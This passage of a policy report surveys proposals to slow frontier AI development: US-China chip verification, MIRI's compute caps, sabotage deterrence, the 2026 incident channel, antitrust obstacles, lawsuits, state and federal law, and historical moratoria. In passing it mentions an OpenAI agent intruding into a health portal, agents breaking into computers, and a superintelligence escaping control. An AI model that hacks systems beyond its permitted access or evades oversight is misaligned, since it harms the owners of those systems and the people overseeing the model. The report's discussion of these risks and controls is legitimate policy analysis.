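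Each country would move most of its chips to sites that the other can audit, and auditors in chip factories would track new chips to the same sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that each country could then be confident of knowing where at least 98.5% of the other's chips were. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions. Verification might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

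They also say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The square-root rule gives this some support. If a country's open projects used 15% of its chips for capabilities research and a secret one used the missing 1.5%, the secret project would have a tenth of the compute and work about a third as fast. However, it would start from nearly the same algorithms, because Plan A requires research to be very open. The open projects' speed advantage would also shrink if they slowed further.

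The political criticism also centres on openness. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Verification cannot resolve this disagreement, because it shows only whether the parties are keeping a deal they have already made. The two governments might reach a deal if both came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

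Critics have also called chip tracking Orwellian, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that description. The regulation concerns specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, so it need not involve watching ordinary people. A harder objection is that researchers who remain free to publish might find an algorithm so efficient that the data centres are no longer needed. A member of the project replied to one such critic that stricter limits on what researchers may tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

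#### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would restrict AI research, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so developers could not train it again under the agreement, although people could keep using it. A model trained with 10^26 operations is 100 times over the limit, but if efficiency kept tripling every year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit in a little over four years. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when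 it delivered about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

The proposed limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations but only two weeks to perform 10^22. The limit would therefore do much more to prevent forbidden runs than to prevent unapproved medium-sized ones.

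Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

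The agreement would last until researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also admit that leaving chips in existence would let a country that openly broke the agreement move quickly. They mainly argue that even a 10% risk of extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. Neither government has accepted that premise, so Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then adding the restrictions in stages.

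#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will act to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance could spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to ruin its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. Because each side expects this response, the threat should deter both from trying.

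Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts. The paper he co-wrote two months later suggests that trying too openly to win could provoke an attack. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and give each other more insight into their projects.

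This plan has one great advantage over the others: no government has to trust another or make concessions in a treaty. But nuclear deterrence depends on signals that both sides can recognise, such as a missile launch, and an intelligence explosion has no obvious equivalent. It could begin in an existing data centre, during work that looks much like the previous month's. The rival would have to attack after the danger was clear but before the project succeeded, and in a fast explosion that might leave only weeks. If it attacked too early, it could start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary training run.

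Sabotage also works poorly against research that a few people can do on a small number of chips, or against a finished model with copies in many places. And the threat of sabotage deters countries only from trying to gain dominance. Two countries that stayed close enough in capability to feel safe from each other could reach superintelligence together without either having a reason to attack.

### The incident channel of September 2026

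Actual cooperation is far more modest than any of these plans. At talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit a few days later (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The two governments also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis*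 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The two countries' leaders then met again in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new American chip curbs as a test of the improved relations.

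An incident channel does not slow AI development, and its details are still unsettled. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a notification. The governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify, and probably assign technical staff to the work. They would also need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. OpenAI took months to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion into the health portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government could not have used the channel until OpenAI told it about the intrusion.

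## Who could impose a slowdown and whether they would

Even an international deal would need someone in each country who could restrain its companies. In the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, that could be the companies themselves, the courts, the states or the federal government. So far only companies have slowed any frontier training, each on its own and for a matter of weeks.

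### A single company

The head of an AI company can stop a training run the same day, without a law or a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown some willingness to do so, but their rivals kept working. Anthropic conceded in its June essay that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

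Investors add to the pressure. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a costly decision by these companies would affect the whole economy. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

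*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic's shares rose 5% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. This may not show that investors will tolerate restraint, because he published the essay on Monday night, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and the rise may have come before the news.

As AI research becomes more automated, a company that stops alone falls further behind. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind, but a rival with fully automated research might make several months' progress in that time. Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

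### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that tens of thousands of people signed but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

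The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from inside the companies. Its signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

| | 2023 letter | July 2026 statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | Tens of thousands of people, mostly outside the leading companies | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies |
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, with governments to step in if they refused | The US government |
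| Request | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development |
| Duration | At least six months | None |

The 2026 signatories say that the world may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do it. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, name a speed, date or level of danger at which a slowdown should begin, or commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment urging companies to start designing tools for buying time before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

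This modest request is easier to grant than a six-month pause, and the people making it know far more about the work. It also didn't require the government to do anything specific. Two months later, the White House published an agreement with the companies that included no such effort.

### Companies acting together

If no company will slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together, though American competition law may forbid such an agreement.

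Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement between rivals to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

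Felstead finds that the legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The features that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

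Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition might lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. A judge might be more sympathetic if the danger were human extinction, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it before knowing how a judge would rule.

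Other specialists are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output and is therefore lawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view but also describes a European case against carmakers. They worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard could face a similar accusation if they also agreed not to exceed it.

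The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers accused the companies of conspiring to make their products worse than they would have been under competition. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes the chief executives' public replies to Amodei and the July statement.

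A plaintiff who wins under the Sherman Act receives three times the loss. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 10% less for a year. The loss would be $480 million, and the companies would owe $1.44 billion. The subscribers would first have to prove that the companies had agreed to slow down, and public statements supporting the idea are fairly weak evidence of an agreement.

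Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request to Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the antitrust division offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

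Officials could reassure companies without an antitrust exemption. In 2014 they issued a statement that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar one could cover dangerous model behaviour. As Mondaq points out, though, the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development, and official guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the existing law on joint research ventures offers only partial protection.

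Companies can probably share safety information now, but an agreement firm enough to slow them all needs government help. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

### Courts

A judge can order a company to stop, whether or not its rivals do. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court ban business practices that violate other laws. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. In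 2025, for instance, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

The groups seeking a court-ordered freeze on AI development have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they did, because they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harm AI is doing. California's Supreme Court accepted this argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to decide what counts as a new model, how long the freeze should last and what evidence would end it. Specialists still disagree about these questions after years of work.

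Earlier lawsuits did not stop AI developers. A 2023 class action asked a court to freeze development of OpenAI's products until the company took certain safety measures, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. When a Hawaii resident sued in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

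State governments may be more persuasive plaintiffs. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. In October eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to users, seeking an order that would bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. No company can currently meet that condition, so the order would effectively ban OpenAI from developing such models while its competitors could continue.

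### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a similar law.

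Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits how fast a company can develop AI. A company could double its pace every month and comply with both laws, as long as it published its safety framework and reported its accidents. The fines are also small. The RAISE Act fines a company at most $1 million for a first violation, and the smallest company it covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that much about every 18 hours. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its own separate safety policy, so even a cautious company may treat the legal document as a formality.

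It is uncertain whether a state could go further. The US Constitution limits a state's power to interfere with commerce in other states, and an article in Lawfare argues that rules about training would exceed that limit, because a company trains one model for the whole country. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig farming that changed how farmers in other states raised their pigs. The article argues that AI is different, but the decision gives states a reasonable argument that they can regulate training.

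Congress could also override state laws. The White House made a nonbinding proposal to do this in March 2026. Amodei opposes a broad override and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Powers the federal government already has

No American statute explicitly lets the government cap the pace of AI development. LawAI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. It identified the Defense Production Act and the export control rules as among the most promising existing laws for putting part of such a system in place.

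The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In principle, a president might use it to direct chips away from capabilities research. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, since rescinded, to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, argues that parts of that order went beyond the act. A cap on the chips used for capabilities research would be far more intrusive than a reporting rule, and companies would challenge it. The act also expires unless Congress renews it, and its latest extension ends in September 2026, according to an article in Lawfare.

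The US government has already used export controls against frontier models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider one in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the testing scheme is now voluntary in name only, and that a president could secretly use it to favour one company over another.

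These events show that a determined administration can block a company's release of a model without waiting for Congress. But blocking a release does not slow the company's own research. Export controls also do not obviously apply to training a model inside the United States, because nothing is exported.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. It concedes that some of its proposals may need legislation from Congress, and an agency with the power to compel audits might need it too. In an emergency, companies would probably comply with a government request to pause for a few weeks, whatever the law said, but a cap meant to last for years would have to withstand legal challenges.

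### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems.
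2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also contains nothing about the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

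A company that kept all four promises would be more likely to notice a disaster like the attack on Hugging Face early, but the promises would not limit how fast it could train its next model.

Trump seems open to safety measures that companies adopt themselves and to talks with China, but he has not supported a limit on the speed of AI development. In September he called fears of AI a hoax. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

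### A new federal law

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in his November essay. Common Dreams describes what each would require:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A new model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
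- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Only the last two directly limit speed, though the power to block a model could also cause delay. Amodei would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to evade them, unless the law specifies who judges the reports and what happens when one is inadequate.

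Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban is simpler to explain to voters than a more limited restriction, but it would still require a way to tell when a model was approaching superintelligence.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take over in January 2027. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that this makes an AI law more likely but that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a law that slows AI development needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

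### Public opinion

Rodriguez says that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. People can hold that view without supporting any particular law.

Polls that offer a choice also find a large majority for caution. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position, which is a reason to give its result less weight than Gallup's.

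Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026. Neither asked people what they would give up for a slowdown, such as a new medicine or part of America's lead over China. Politicians can be fairly confident that voters would accept safety rules, but they know much less about how voters would react to a cap that hurt the stock market.

### Regulatory capture and marketing

Some critics think the companies are asking for restraint because they would profit from it. Clubic reports that David Sacks has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using the antitrust exemption as a pretext for a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, though they want properly structured talks on safety. Warnings about a dangerously powerful product can also serve as advertising, and Punto Informatico observes that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models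 after calling for a slowdown.

The suspicion is more convincing for some proposals than for others. An antitrust exemption would let the largest companies coordinate without imposing any duty on them. Expensive audits would burden a small company more than Anthropic, unless the law exempted small companies, as the RAISE Act does. But a waiting period would most burden the company with the best model, which would otherwise gain the most from using that model. Lawmakers therefore don't need to determine whether Amodei is sincere. They can judge each rule by whom it burdens, and accept a waiting period even if they refuse the antitrust exemption.

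### Earlier restraints on technology

Scientists have stopped promising work before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that can live in people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into rules the next year.

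That moratorium lasted only seven months and covered a few clearly defined experiments. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public grants that they could lose. The first company founded to exploit the technique did not open until 1976. Researchers could also make the work safer by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

Frontier AI resembles this case in that only a few organisations can do the work, but it lacks almost all the other conditions that helped. Private investors pay for it, its products already earn billions, capabilities research is hard to define, and nobody knows how to build a frontier model that cannot function outside its enclosure.

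The restraint on human reproductive cloning has held for much longer. Nobody has produced a verified human clone since the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, was announced in 1997. Dozens of countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal ban. The technique was also dangerous and unreliable, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Most people found the idea repellent, and few stood to gain from it. A country does not fall behind its rivals by refusing to clone people, but it might by giving up advanced AI.

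Even a strong taboo can fail to stop a determined individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite a broad consensus among researchers that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Punishing him afterward was adequate because the harm was limited to a few people, but punishment would be no use after a superintelligence had escaped.

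The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. It banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its leading members. The Soviet government secretly expanded its weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

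The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Much of the banned work could pass for medical or agricultural research, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons were valuable and suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Governments have similar reasons to cheat on an AI agreement. Small-scale research on algorithms would be at least as easy to disguise, though the largest training runs would be much harder to hide.
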